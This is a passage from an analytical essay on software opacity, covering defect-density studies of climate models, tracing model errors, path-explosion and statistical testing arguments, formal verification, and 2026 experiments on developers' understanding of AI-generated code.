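These figures are good evidence that interaction makes defects harder to fix, but they don't settle who is right. The concentration of defects in certain components fits Newman's view, because we would expect size alone to spread them more evenly. It is also encouraging for maintainers, who know where to look first. But the same components kept causing trouble over several releases, which looks a lot like entrenchment.

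The study covers a single system, so it can't show that better architecture would have prevented the defects. Showing that would require a comparison with a well-designed system of the same size and age. If the worst components handled the hardest tasks, they might have had many defects under any design. Newman says that up to 20 per cent of the defects in a large system come from architectural decisions, which leaves at least 80 per cent with other causes, such as ordinary programming mistakes.

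A more basic difficulty with using these records to test Lenhard and Winsberg's claim is that researchers can count the changes that corrected a defect only if somebody corrected it. Correcting a defect usually requires some idea of its cause, and a failure that no one could explain would leave at most an open complaint. The records therefore show that programmers traced many faults through several components, with considerable effort, but not how many faults no one could explain.

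### Few defects in climate models

Pipitone and Easterbrook (2012), in *Assessing climate model software quality*, measured defect density, the number of defects per thousand lines of code, in two full climate models and one ocean model. They used the labels C1, C2 and C3 to keep the modelling centres anonymous. They compared the models with well-known open-source programs, including the Apache web server and VTK, a package for drawing scientific data.

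They counted defects in two ways. They searched programmers' notes on their changes for words such as "bug" and "fix", and they separately counted formal defect reports that programmers had marked as fixed. They also had to decide which version of a program each defect belonged to. One method took the defects that came up within a six-month interval around a version's release, and another took all defects between its release and the next. These are the medians:

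| Program | Fixes, six-month interval | Reports, six-month interval | Fixes, until next release | Reports, until next release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 (ocean model) | 0.540 | 0.475 | 0.752 | 0.284 |
| C2 | 1.169 | 0.073 | 0.773 | 0.060 |
| C3 | 0.838 | 0.191 | 0.522 | 0.124 |
| Apache | 3.586 | 0.755 | 12.503 | 3.436 |
| VTK | 1.217 | 0.010 | 0.776 | 0.009 |

Pipitone and Easterbrook cite a rule of thumb that three to six defects per thousand lines indicate high-quality software. All three models are well below that, and below Apache on every count. Pipitone and Easterbrook conclude that the models' software is at least as good as that of the comparison projects. This seems too generous for VTK, which has fewer reported defects than any of the three models. The results also depend heavily on how defects are counted. C2 has about twice the defect density of C1 when measured by fixes in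 the six-month interval, but C1 has more than six times that of C2 when measured by reports.

Shape of Code's *Low defect density implies climate code less, not more, reliable* (2012), a blog post about the study, interprets the same numbers the opposite way. The easiest way to get a low defect density is to do little searching for defects. Apache's millions of users test it constantly, whereas a climate model tends to have users at only one site. Suppose one program has ten defects per thousand lines and its users find 5 per cent of them, while another has two and its users find 90 per cent. Their recorded densities are 0.5 and 1.8, so the program with five times the actual density has less than a third of the recorded density.

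An air traffic control system in the published figures has a density of 0.8, about the same as the climate models. Its developers used formal methods, expensive mathematical techniques for specifying and checking software, so one would expect a low density. We can't tell from the density alone whether the climate modellers were equally careful or just had fewer people looking for mistakes.

Pipitone and Easterbrook discuss this problem themselves, and only some of their explanations for the low defect densities are reassuring. The modellers are experts in the science, and colleagues inspect each change closely. But scientists regularly use only a few of a model's many possible configurations, so faults in the rest may go unnoticed. They may also accept defects that don't affect their scientific results, which builds up technical debt. Bugs are also harder to find when they do little harm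 to the forecast. One modeller told Pipitone and Easterbrook that the climate has many ways of moving energy around, which makes a model "tolerant to the inclusion of bugs".

Wrong answers from a climate model are also hard to recognise, because nobody has the correct answers for the climate of 2100. Even where measurements exist, a model's approximations produce some error, and the effect of a programming mistake can be hard to distinguish from it. Pipitone and Easterbrook describe an older experiment by Les Hatton, who compared nine programs for processing seismic data. Given the same input, the programs were supposed to do the same thing, but their results agreed only to one significant digit. Someone who used just one of them might never have suspected a problem.

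Newman cites the study as some evidence that not all climate models are as impenetrable as Lenhard and Winsberg suggest. The evidence is weak because the study measures defect density, and a model with no programming mistakes could still be too intricate for anyone to say which sub-model caused which result. The log entries are more useful here than the totals. In one, a programmer adds starting values that a routine had lacked, and in another, a programmer corrects an error in how the ice deforms. Climate modellers evidently do trace some faults to particular places in the code.

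### Whether age or size is to blame

Lenhard quotes two software developers, Foote and Yoder, who think the most common architecture in practice is the "big ball of mud", a haphazard structure that results more from expediency than from design. They write that even tidy systems erode as requirements change, though a sustained effort to reorganise the code can prevent this.

The computer scientist Meir Lehman, who studied the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, formulated laws of software evolution from the 1970s onwards. One law is that a program in everyday use has to keep changing or it becomes less and less satisfactory. Another is that its complexity increases as it changes, unless somebody works to reduce it. He later added that such programs keep growing, and that their quality appears to decline unless people adapt them to changes in their surroundings.

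Examples of this growth are easy to find. According to Shape of Code, the climate model of the UK's Meteorological Office grew from 100,000 lines to more than 800,000 in 15 years. Lehman also expected growth to slow as complexity increased, but the evidence for this is mixed. Godfrey and Tu reported in 2000 that Linux, the open-source operating system, had been growing faster and faster. Much of the new code consisted of drivers, which connect the system to particular devices and are largely independent of each other. A program can therefore become much larger without a matching increase in interaction between its parts.

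The law about complexity is harder to test because of the word "unless". A program that becomes more complex fits the law, but so does one that becomes simpler, because the simplification can be put down to work somebody did. The law is still a useful warning against adding features for years without reorganising the program. But it doesn't establish that old programs must be opaque, and in this respect Lehman is closer to Newman than to Lenhard and Winsberg.

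Old programs tend to be large, so the effects of age and size are difficult to separate. Suppose a program grows from 100 components to 800 over 15 years and its faults become much harder to trace. This may be because its developers forgot why they built it as they did, because the number of pairs of components rose from 4,950 to 319,600, or both. The number of pairs would be the same if a much larger team had written all 800 components last year. Defect density (defects per line of code) doesn't remove the effect of size, because the code grows about eightfold if the components stay the same length, while the number of pairs grows about 65-fold.

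To separate the effects of age from those of size, researchers would need old programs that stayed small and new programs that were large from the start, with similar purposes and similarly thorough testing. The old programs would still be a biased sample, because owners sometimes abandon a program that nobody can maintain any longer, and a study of programs still in use would miss those cases.

### Errors that climate scientists traced

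O'Loughlin tests Lenhard and Winsberg's claim more directly, by looking at cases where scientists tried to find out why a climate model was wrong. He points out that Lenhard and Winsberg grant some successes, which is hard to reconcile with the view that such diagnosis is impossible. Their evidence of failure also comes mostly from projects that compare many models. In one of these, which began in 1989, 31 groups ran their atmosphere models with the same sea temperatures. The models differed in many ways at once, and detailed knowledge of each stayed mostly with the team that built it. Disagreements between the models would have been hard to explain even if each team had understood its own model perfectly.

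Some scientists in that project did find causes. Gleckler and colleagues (1995) used 15 of the models to calculate how much heat the oceans would have to carry towards the poles. In some models, the heat went the wrong way across much of the Southern Hemisphere, north instead of south. The researchers suspected the clouds, because earlier work had shown that the effect of clouds on radiation differed between models. When they replaced the models' cloud effects with observed values and repeated the calculation, the heat no longer went the wrong way.

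This is a better test than noticing that the clouds look wrong, because the explanation predicted what the correction would do. But it doesn't identify the faulty line or equation, and Gleckler and colleagues did not examine how each model represented its clouds.

Sengupta and Boyle (1997) compared four models that had all started from the same code. Three of them also used the same sub-model for convection, the rising of humid air that forms some clouds, but those three did not make similar errors. Differences in how the models treated land and radiation seemed to matter more. In this case, knowing which code the models had inherited would have been a poor guide to what was wrong with them.

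Diagnosis was easier for Pitari and colleagues (2014), who compared four models' simulations of spraying sulphur dioxide into the upper atmosphere. One model left out the chemical reactions on the surface of the resulting particles, and the researchers could connect this omission with that model's different results for ozone and polar temperature. With only four models, they could describe each one in detail and draw on what people already knew about its past performance.

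In O'Loughlin's most striking example, scientists at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research ran one model nearly 300 times. It had become too warm when they gave it new data on emissions, and they varied its configuration until they found that the parts that produce clouds were the main cause. These scientists knew what changes the model had gone through during its development. A recorded history can be a great help in finding causes. If version 1 of a program works and version 1,000 doesn't, a programmer can test version 500, then 250 or 750, and find the change that made the difference in about ten steps. (For the shop, this would lead her to the arrival of the averaging routine, and she would still have to discover the -1 for herself.)

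These cases refute the claim that nobody can ever trace a climate model's errors to its parts. Lenhard and Winsberg could reply that analytic understanding also requires knowing *how much* each part contributes to an error. O'Loughlin finds this requirement obscure, and an example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that a new cloud sub-model alone makes the simulated world 1 degree warmer, new emissions data alone make it 0.5 degrees warmer, and both together make it 3 degrees warmer. The sub-model accounts for 1 degree of the warming if we add it first, but 2.5 degrees if we add it after the emissions data. Both calculations are correct, so there is no single answer to how much of the warming is due to the sub-model.

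Lenhard and Winsberg are right about that much, but the difficulty comes from interaction and would be the same in a perfectly documented model that excellent engineers wrote last month. The difficulty also doesn't prevent a repair, since scientists who know that the new clouds respond too strongly to the emissions can work on that response without first dividing up the 3 degrees.

History can affect how much work it takes to find out where to look. Suppose a model has 20 sub-models, each with an old and a new version. Testing the original model, each single replacement and each pair of replacements takes 211 runs, which a team that can manage 300 could do. Testing every combination would take more than a million. Scientists therefore have to begin with a good guess, and O'Loughlin's cases suggest that they often have one. They know from experience that clouds cause problems and that a certain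 convection scheme starts too easily.

Much of this knowledge is undocumented. O'Loughlin proposes that modellers record it in an "error repertoire", a list of past errors, their sources and the methods that exposed them, with guidance for new cases. He also wants modellers to state which errors they expect before they look at a model's results, so they are less likely to settle for a convenient explanation afterwards. He suggests starting with three or four models, because the knowledge needed to cover all of the roughly one hundred models is spread among too many people.

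## Mathematical arguments: how much behaviour can be checked

Twenty climate sub-models with two versions each allow more than a million combinations, too many for a team to run. An ordinary program has far more than twenty points where it can branch. Symons and Horner (2014), in *Software Intensive Science*, argue that scientists therefore can't know the distribution of errors (roughly, where they occur and how often) in most of the software they use. Their arithmetic is sound apart from one slip, but it may not measure opacity, and people may be able to learn about a program's errors without trying every case.

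### How paths multiply

A condition such as "is the average below 25?" gives a program two execution paths. Each further condition doubles the number, so two conditions give four paths and three give eight. With one two-way condition every N lines, a program of M lines has M/N conditions and 2^(M/N) paths. Symons and Horner put the usual rate at about one condition in ten lines. At that rate, a program of 1,000 lines, which is very short for scientific software, has 2^100 paths, or about 1.27 × 10^30.

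A tester who could run and check one path every second would need about 4 × 10^22 years, roughly three trillion times the age of the universe. Symons and Horner (2019), in *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification*, use rounder numbers and get ten trillion. A faster computer hardly helps, because one a thousand times as fast could handle only ten more conditions in the same time. Symons and Horner also imagine a test that takes only as long as light needs to travel one metre. Even at that speed, testing the 1,000-line program would take about ten thousand times the age of the universe.

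They think that the largest typical program anyone could test completely has about 300 lines. They mistakenly give such a program roughly 10^8 paths. It would have 2^30, or about 1.07 × 10^9, and testing that many would take 34 years rather than the five to ten they allow. A program with 10^8 paths would have about 270 lines. The correction doesn't affect their argument, since they say that almost all modern scientific software has more than 50,000 lines.

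The formula is only a rough guide. It leaves out loops, which add paths, and it assumes that the program checks every condition in turn. If a program reaches each condition only when the previous one was false, 100 conditions give 101 paths.

### From untested paths to unknown errors

Scientists can't test everything in ordinary science either, so they usually test a random sample, often of only about a hundred cases, and use statistics to estimate how common errors are in the rest. Symons and Horner argue that we can't count on this method for software. Statistical inference treats errors as values of a random variable, and in their view random variables cannot represent the conditions that determine what a program does next. Without statistics, testing every path is the only method they know of that would always work, and it is impossible in practice beyond about 10^8 paths. They conclude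 that nobody can, in general, characterise the distribution of errors in larger programs.

Angius (2014), in *Computational idealizations in software intensive science*, shares their main argument but doubts that it sets software apart. He relates untested paths to the problem of induction. Scientists can't check a law of nature in every case, yet they accept it.

The comparison is fair, but programs are less predictable between tested cases. A physicist who has measured the length of a metal bar at 20 and 30 degrees has good reason to expect a length in between at 25. In the shop's program, changing one customer's age from 35 to 36 in a group of three raises the average by a third of a year, but leaving her age out lowers it by about 12 years, because the missing age is counted as zero.

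Angius also argued that some effective methods exist, including static analysers, which look for errors in code without running it. Horner and Symons (2014), in *Reply to Angius and Primiero on Software Intensive Science*, agree that these tools are powerful and that programmers use them too little. But they point out that a static analyser can't take account of values that are known only when the program runs. They also explain that to "characterise" a distribution of errors means to state all the necessary and sufficient conditions that describe it. This standard is so demanding that someone could know a lot about a program's errors without meeting it.

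Primiero (2014) is more sympathetic in *On the ontology of the computing process and the epistemology of the computed*. He adds that a specification, the statement of what a program should do, is always incomplete because its author can't foresee every circumstance of use. Even a tester who tried every path would be comparing the results with an incomplete standard. He also notes that the importance of conditions depends on the programming language, so two programs that solve the same problem may have very different numbers of paths. Horner and Symons reply, correctly, that a given program still has a definite path count. But if rewriting a program can change the count without changing any result, the count is a doubtful measure of how hard the program's behaviour is to know.

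Horner and Symons's own later work also shows that people can learn something about errors in large programs. In *Understanding Error Rates in Software Engineering* (2019), they reviewed about a hundred papers on software errors, 11 of which met their criteria, and found a fairly steady average of one to two observable errors per hundred lines, whatever the program was for. At that rate, a program of 100,000 lines would have 1,000 to 2,000 errors. The rate is many times the defect densities that Pipitone and Easterbrook found in climate models, perhaps because the studies count different things. It also doesn't measure how often a program fails, since an error may affect anywhere from none to all of the program's customers.

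### Interaction matters more than the number of paths

Suppose the shop prints customer cards with 100 optional lines, each controlled by its own condition, and no condition affects any other. The program has 2^100 paths, but a programmer can check each condition once with the line present and once with it absent. Those 200 checks would take less than four minutes at one per second. The program is hardly opaque, even though it has as many paths as Symons and Horner's example.

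If the conditions can interact in pairs, she has to try four combinations for each of 4,950 pairs, or 19,800 in total. If they can interact in threes, she has to try 1,293,600. She needs to try all 2^100 only if any condition might interact with any combination of the others. The amount of checking therefore depends mainly on how many conditions can act together. *Design for Validation*, by the NASA researchers Johnson and Butler, similarly argues that reliability analysis is tractable only if few components interact and their interactions are simple.

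The 200 checks are enough only if the programmer already knows that the conditions don't interact. The checks can't establish this, so she has to find out from the code. This is easy if each condition is in a separate module and uses only its own data, but much harder if hundreds of routines can change the same customer record. Newman's case for good architecture is strong here, because a clear boundary between modules can save far more checking than a faster computer can.

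A program with few paths can also be hard to understand. The small network with 21 weights has four units that each pass on either a sum or zero, and its final output is yes or no, so it has at most 32 paths. A tester could run them all in about half a minute without learning what the 0.37 is for.

Testing every path does not guarantee that a program is correct either. For a group of three customers, the shop's program has 15 paths, depending on which ages are missing and whether the group gets a discount. A tester could try a group aged 20, 20 and unknown, which correctly gets a discount, and one aged 60, 60 and unknown, which correctly gets none. With suitable ages, she could get the right answer on 14 of the 15 paths. The other path is for groups with no recorded ages, for which the shop has no rule. She would still miss the fault, which appears with a group aged 30, 40 and unknown, because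 that group follows the same path as the one aged 20, 20 and unknown.

Some errors don't involve conditions. Symons and Horner describe a widely used gravity simulator of about 30,000 lines of code that mixes numbers of different precision in about 10,000 places. Making the precision uniform changes the results, although every arithmetic step looks ordinary.

### Testing a random sample of uses

The weakest step in Symons and Horner's argument is the one about statistics. Suppose the shop wants to know how often its program gets a discount wrong. It draws n groups at random from its real customers, runs the program on them, and has somebody work out the right answers by hand. Let p be the probability that the program is wrong about a randomly drawn group. The chance that it is right about all n groups is (1 − p)^n, which falls as p rises. If the program does get all n right, we can ask how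 large p would have to be for this to have had only a 5 per cent chance:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3
p is about 3/n
```

The last line follows because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. If the true failure rate were higher than about 3/n, a clean record would occur less than 5 per cent of the time. In this sense the shop can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is no higher. After 3,000 groups without a mistake, for example, the bound is about one in 1,000.

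The bound is the same for a program with two paths as for one with 2^100, because the number of paths doesn't appear in this calculation. Similarly, a pollster doesn't need a bigger sample in a bigger country. The same calculation applies to checking random examples from a training set for faults.

Symons and Horner object in *Software Error as a Limit to Inquiry for Finite Agents* that errors in part of a program might not follow any probability distribution, and that a sample might miss that part. But the randomness here comes from how the shop draws its groups. Each group gets either the right discount or the wrong one, however tangled the code is, so the share of wrong discounts is an ordinary proportion. A random sample may miss the bad cases by chance, but the 5 per cent already allows for that.

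They also calculate that testing whether errors across all the paths follow a normal distribution would require a sample that grows exponentially with the number of paths. The shop can estimate one failure rate without knowing whether the errors are normally distributed.

They are right, though, that a clean record doesn't show where the remaining errors are or what causes them. The failures in the shop's program might all involve missing ages, and 3,000 correct discounts wouldn't reveal that. Random testing can therefore give good evidence that a program is reliable without making it any less opaque.

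In practice, the method also requires that someone can recognise a wrong answer, which is often impossible for a forecast of the climate in 2100. The trials must be independent too, so if errors build up while a program runs, each trial has to be a complete run. For a large simulation, that may take weeks.

The bound holds only for the conditions in which the shop drew its sample. Suppose one group in 10,000 has a missing age and the program gets half of those groups wrong. The failure rate is then one in 20,000, and the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 trials is about 86 per cent. Now suppose the shop starts selling online, where giving an age is optional, and 30 per cent of groups have a missing age. If the unchanged program still gets half of them wrong, its failure rate rises to 15 per cent, 3,000 times what it was, even though the original test was sound.

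### One failure in a billion

Random testing works well for a shop that can tolerate one wrong discount in 1,000. For aircraft, engineers may require a failure probability of 10^-9 for a ten-hour flight. By the 3/n rule, showing this with 95 per cent confidence takes three billion such flights without a failure, or about 3.4 million years on a single machine.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated that it would take 10^10 hours on average, or 1.14 million years, just to see the first failure of such a system. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still take 114 years, and they note that tests of such expensive systems rarely use more than ten copies.

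They also considered whether programmers could do better by correcting each error they find and extrapolating from the improvement. In an earlier experiment with six programs, one program's failure rate per input fell from 0.98 after the first correction to 0.00077 after the sixth. If this trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 errors to reach the reliability required for flight, and finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years. The estimates for the other programs range from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These figures all assume that a trend based on a few early corrections holds for extremely rare errors, and nobody has been able to check that assumption.

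The limit depends on how often a program receives input. Butler and Finelli's main figures assume a system that receives ten inputs a second, so a ten-hour flight gives it 360,000 chances to fail. If a system receives only one input a day and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, the average time to the first failure falls to 1.32 years. They doubt that this helps much in practice, because slower systems usually do more work on each input.

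Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They found that combining evidence from testing, the record of corrections, backup systems and good engineering practice supports stronger claims, but these claims often still fall several orders of magnitude short of what some applications require.

Faster computers have since made it possible to simulate far more use. In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) say that this shifts the doubt to other questions, such as whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that judges the answers is correct. They also object to readers who credit them with a fixed numerical limit, because what people can show depends on the system and the evidence. Requirements have also become stricter. The protection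 system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station was allowed to fail at most once in 10^7 demands, while the limit for the EPR, a newer reactor proposed for Britain, was once in 10^9. By the 3/n rule, this raises the number of successful trials needed from 30 million to three billion.

### Proving that a program is correct

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program satisfies a specification. A proof can cover infinitely many cases at once. For example, we can prove that if the shop's averaging routine receives only real ages, its result lies between the lowest and highest ages in the group, for a group of any size. The sum of n ages is at least n times the lowest and at most n times the highest, so dividing the sum by n gives an average between the two.

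To apply this to the whole program, we also have to prove that the first routine always returns a real age. It sometimes returns -1, so the proof fails where the first routine passes its result to the second. This reveals the problem even if no tester thinks of trying a group with a missing age.

But if the specification states only what each routine should do on its own, the proof succeeds and the wrong groups still get discounts.

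Model checking automates part of this work. An algorithm examines a finite model of a system's possible states and either confirms that a stated property holds or finds a counterexample. Symons and Horner (2019) report that engineers have used model checking to verify hardware circuits with at least 10^50 states, far more than the 10^30 paths nobody could test one by one. A large number of possibilities therefore doesn't by itself prevent complete checking. Model checking also exposed errors in the original design of a system meant to protect buildings from earthquakes. Some of those errors would have made buildings less resistant.

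Symons and Horner give several reasons why this doesn't solve the general problem. The checked model may differ from the actual program, and a model that includes everything the program can do may again be too large to check. The checking tool is also a program that may contain errors. This last problem is partly manageable, because checking a proof's steps is fairly simple even when finding the proof is very difficult. A small program can do the checking, and people can examine it with unusual care.

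Symons and Horner also argue that no method could verify every possible program. Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop already implies this. They add that the axioms of arithmetic have infinitely many different models (mathematical structures in which the axioms are true), and that checking a program against each model separately would take infinite time. The need for separate checks is doubtful, because one proof that a statement follows from the axioms shows that it is true in all their models. An engineer needs a proof for only one program, and Symons and Horner acknowledge that probably nobody who works on verification is looking for a method that works for every program.

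The best-known example is the seL4 kernel, the central part of an operating system that controls memory and communication between programs. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, Klein and colleagues (2009) proved that its 8,700 lines of C code satisfy a formal specification. By Symons and Horner's formula, a program of that length has about 10^262 paths. The proof took about 200,000 lines and about 20 person-years of work. The computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare, in a passage reproduced in *Philosophy of Computer Science*, hoped for "a confidence limited only by the reliability of the electronics". The 2009 proof came closer to that than any amount of testing could, but it assumed that the compiler and about 600 lines of lower-level code were correct, as well as the hardware.

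NASA has argued that engineers must use formal methods for life-critical systems because testing cannot measure a failure rate of one in a billion. That is a good reason to use them, but it doesn't show that verified systems fail that rarely. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody collects figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis raised an older objection, that constant change and complicated specifications would make program proofs hard to justify and manage. seL4 shows that both problems can sometimes be overcome, but it is small, and its developers designed it with proof in mind. An old program of ten thousand routines may have no specification to prove anything against, and writing one means deciding what each part is supposed to do, including the forgotten line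 about groups of seven.

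## Experiments and interviews: how well developers understand their own systems

Whoever wrote the line about groups of seven presumably knew what it was for. In 1985 the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that such knowledge, which he called the programmers' theory of the program, is essential to a program. Ginac (2026), in *Epistemological Debt*, describes it as the knowledge that lets programmers say what a program does, modify it and work out why it has failed. In a passage quoted in *Knowledge as Code* (2026), Naur wrote that a program's text and documentation had "proved insufficient as a carrier of some of the most important design ideas". According to Ginac, he also held that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. After that, nobody understands the program well enough to change it safely, even though anyone can still read the code.

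A weak version of this claim is easy to accept, because programmers rarely write down everything they know. Ginac attributes to Naur the stronger claim that documentation can't express the theory. This seems too strong for much of the shop's program. The second author would have learned about the -1 from a ten-word comment, and another comment could have explained the groups of seven. The stronger claim is more plausible for the skill of answering new questions. If the shop wants to offer a discount to school classes, an experienced programmer knows where the change belongs and what it might break, but nobody could have written down the answer to every such question in advance.

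*Knowledge as Code* takes the opposite view to Naur's, at least for coding agents. These are programs built on large language models (neural networks trained on text) that can read and change code with little supervision. They keep no memory between sessions, so the theory has to exist outside them, mainly in the code, where people can also inspect and run it. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) similarly holds that well-written prose can convey a program's theory very effectively.

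For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), Lyu, Williams and colleagues interviewed 20 people who build coding agents and surveyed 80 more. One interviewee said that some knowledge passes only by word of mouth, and that a new developer can ask a colleague why the code looks as it does, "but the model has no way to ask". Yet writing recurring knowledge down as reusable instructions for agents was judged effective in 83.8 per cent of the survey's ratings. It seems that people can write down much of what they know about a program but often don't, and that this is enough to make an old program opaque.

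Ginac thinks that generated code creates a problem Naur didn't consider. Naur described people losing a theory they once had, but if a programmer accepts code from a language model without working through it, there may never have been a theory. Naur's remedy for a dead program was to discard the text and solve the problem again, which would give the new programmers a theory of their own. A model can now produce the new text in an afternoon, but the programmers learn little from it.

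A programmer's theory can also go out of date. In Ginac's example, an engineer writes the part of a payment service that retries failed charges, including a check that ignores any charge whose reference number it has already seen. Over six months, she approves a series of generated changes to this code, all of which pass the tests. Customers then start paying twice. She looks first at her check, which still works as written. But one of the changes gives every retry a new reference number, so the check no longer recognizes repeat charges. Ginac offers this as an illustration and has no data on how often it happens.

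### An experiment with inserted faults

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested whether people understand code better if they wrote it themselves. Their 35 participants were students, university staff and professional developers who knew at least some Java. The study had a crossover design, so each person wrote one program alone, produced another with the help of a language model, and only read the description of a third. The researchers varied which task went with which condition.

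The tasks were to remove the last line break from a piece of text, turn percentages into grades, and calculate invoices. Each required a single method, Java's name for a routine. Participants read the description before learning whether they could use the model. They had to correct any program that failed the researchers' tests, and they didn't know that a test of their understanding would follow.

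The experimenter then put four faults into each participant's two programs, for instance by adding 1 to a number or reversing a condition. For the third task, participants received a finished program they had never seen, with five faults. They had to find the faults by reading, without running the code. These are the results:

| | Self-written | Generated | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
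| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Average seconds per fault found | 37.1 | 60.4 | 108.5 |
| Seconds per fault found, adjusted estimate | 32.5 | 41.6 | 87.2 |

Participants were about 20 per cent faster on self-written than on generated code and found about 11 per cent more of the faults. Both figures are plain averages. The researchers tested for statistical significance on a combined measure, the seconds a participant needed per fault found. The adjusted estimates in the last row come from that analysis, which accounts for differences between the tasks and in participants' experience and skill.

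By this measure, participants needed 21.7 per cent less time with code they had written themselves than with code they had generated (p = 0.043). The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a saving of about 1 per cent to about 38 per cent, so the true effect could be tiny or quite large. The difference between generated and unseen code was much clearer, with participants needing 52.3 per cent less time for code they had generated (p < 0.001). They evidently learned something by writing prompts and checking the answers.

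The smaller of these differences also depends on the analysis. Participants had rated how well they understood each of their solutions, and when the researchers adjusted for these ratings, the difference between self-written and generated code was no longer significant (p = 0.273). This doesn't refute the original result, because the second analysis had fewer observations and adjusted for something related to the effect itself. Someone who understands her generated code less well will probably rate her understanding lower, so adjusting for the rating removes part of the effect the researchers were looking for.

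The search for faults is less clearly a measure of understanding. Participants said they recognised 59.3 per cent of the faults they found in self-written code because they remembered the original, compared with 34.3 per cent in generated code. Someone can remember that a line used to contain a plus sign without knowing why it was there. Participants also searched for the faults in the same session in which they had produced the code, and memory for exact lines would probably fade sooner than knowledge of the design.

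The model saved about ten minutes of programming time, which averaged 14 minutes 31 seconds with it and 24 minutes 41 seconds without it. The later search took only half a minute longer, so a programmer would have to repeat it about 20 times to lose the time she had saved. This calculation leaves out the faults she missed, and a single one could take up far more than ten minutes. Participants also didn't seem to check generated code any more thoroughly than their own. One of them described the process as "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self."

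### From one method to a large program

Participants needed only one short program to search for the faults, and each inserted fault was one wrong line. The shop's fault comes from the way two routines interact, so someone who remembered every line she had written would still miss it if she had never read the routine that returns the -1. The experiment therefore provides evidence about people's knowledge of parts, but very little about their knowledge of how those parts interact.

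Three participants expected the difference between self-written and generated code to grow with the size of the task. That is plausible, but the difference might instead shrink for an individual programmer, because other people write most of a large program. Suppose ten people each produce a tenth of a program, faults are spread evenly, and the experiment's adjusted estimates apply. A programmer who wrote her own tenth then needs on average 0.1 × 32.5 + 0.9 × 87.2 = 81.7 seconds per fault. If she generated it, she needs 82.6 seconds, about 1 per cent more. Her weaker understanding of that tenth matters more to her nine colleagues, who can no longer count on her to explain it.

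The comparison with unseen code is therefore probably more relevant to large programs. A newcomer to an old system is in that position for all of it, and even an experienced maintainer is in it for most of it. (Two of the three unseen programs came from a language model, so this was not purely a test of reading other people's work.)

Few other experiments have looked at how well people understand their own code. Oertel and colleagues checked a review of 95 experiments on understanding code and found none that measured this. They also summarise several recent studies of AI assistance, which had mixed results.

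Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 developers learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI assistance scored lower on a quiz afterwards, especially if they had let the AI write the code. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, quote Shen and Tamkin's finding that this loss came "without delivering significant efficiency gains on average". Qiao and co-authors (2026) gave 15 people tasks in an existing codebase, which is closer to maintaining an old program. An AI assistant improved their performance on the tasks but not their understanding of the code. Participants who kept checking the assistant's work tended to understand more.

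Alakmeh and co-authors (2026) found no major difference in understanding between people who worked with AI and people who worked without it, which is a reason not to treat the loss of understanding as inevitable. But their 21 participants were too few to rule out an effect of the size that Oertel and colleagues found, which was only just significant with 35 people who each worked both with and without AI. Alakmeh and co-authors also identified a group who did well only while they had the AI and struggled to understand the code or apply what they had learned elsewhere. Heavy use of the AI may have caused this, or people who found the tasks hard may have relied on the AI more.

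How much people delegate may matter more than whether they use AI. Balepur and co-authors (2026) had 54 students build a website with either a coding agent or a chatbot. The students with the agent scored substantially lower on questions about what their code contained and what it was for. In Oertel's experiment, people who used more of the model's lines and copied more of the task description into their prompts took longer to find faults, though the researchers hadn't planned that analysis.

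None of these experiments can show what a developer still knows after five years. Oertel and colleagues cite two earlier studies of how well developers remember their own systems, by Krüger and co-authors (2018) and by Krüger and Hebig (2020). In both, developers assessed their own knowledge, and in the later one they also answered questions about the systems. The questions are important because self-assessment is a doubtful measure of forgetting. A programmer who has forgotten that -1 means "age unknown" may also have forgotten that the convention existed.

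### Cognitive debt in practitioners' accounts

Developers have recently started to call this problem cognitive debt. In *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026) define it as the accumulated gap between what a person or team understands about software and what they need to understand for their present or future work. By this definition, it isn't a problem if one programmer has never read the averaging routine, as long as a colleague knows it well. A routine that nobody will ever need to change or explain creates little debt even if no one understands it.

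They reviewed 76 sources, mostly blog posts and articles by practitioners, published between February 2025 and September 2026. Several describe cognitive debt as building up unnoticed while the code works and the tests pass, then becoming visible when somebody has to change or repair the program. According to one source, a fault that would take ten minutes to fix when someone understands the system can take four hours to investigate when nobody does. Another source's description of lost reasons, "the codebase persists. The justification does not," is much like Naur's.

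We can't infer from the review how common any of this is. The researchers searched for phrases such as "cognitive debt" and "loss of understanding", so they mostly found people who already thought there was a problem, and they deliberately reported no frequencies. The number of sources also peaked in March 2026, the month after Margaret-Anne Storey, one of the review's co-authors, popularised the term "cognitive debt" in a widely read post. Some writers may have learned from her how to describe their experience, and others may have been joining the discussion.

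Lyu's interviews give more detail about how such a gap arises. One developer said that a week's changes used to be a few hundred lines but could now be 10,000 or 20,000, and that people had started to give up on reading them. Another had written no code for six months but had probably submitted more than 100,000 lines. Interviewees also said that agents tend to add conditions and new helper routines instead of reorganising existing code. One found the same thousand lines in two places, along with a function that nothing used. This looks very much like the way kludges accumulate in climate models, but over weeks instead of decades.

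Lyu and colleagues describe developers who knowingly put off understanding their code, whereas Tavantzis and colleagues emphasise debt that nobody notices. One interviewee knew there was "a landmine in the AI-generated code" but felt he had to keep going. Some teams hand the repair work back to an agent and rely on tests to catch mistakes. Survey respondents rated this practice effective 53.9 per cent of the time, the lowest figure for any of the 12 practices.

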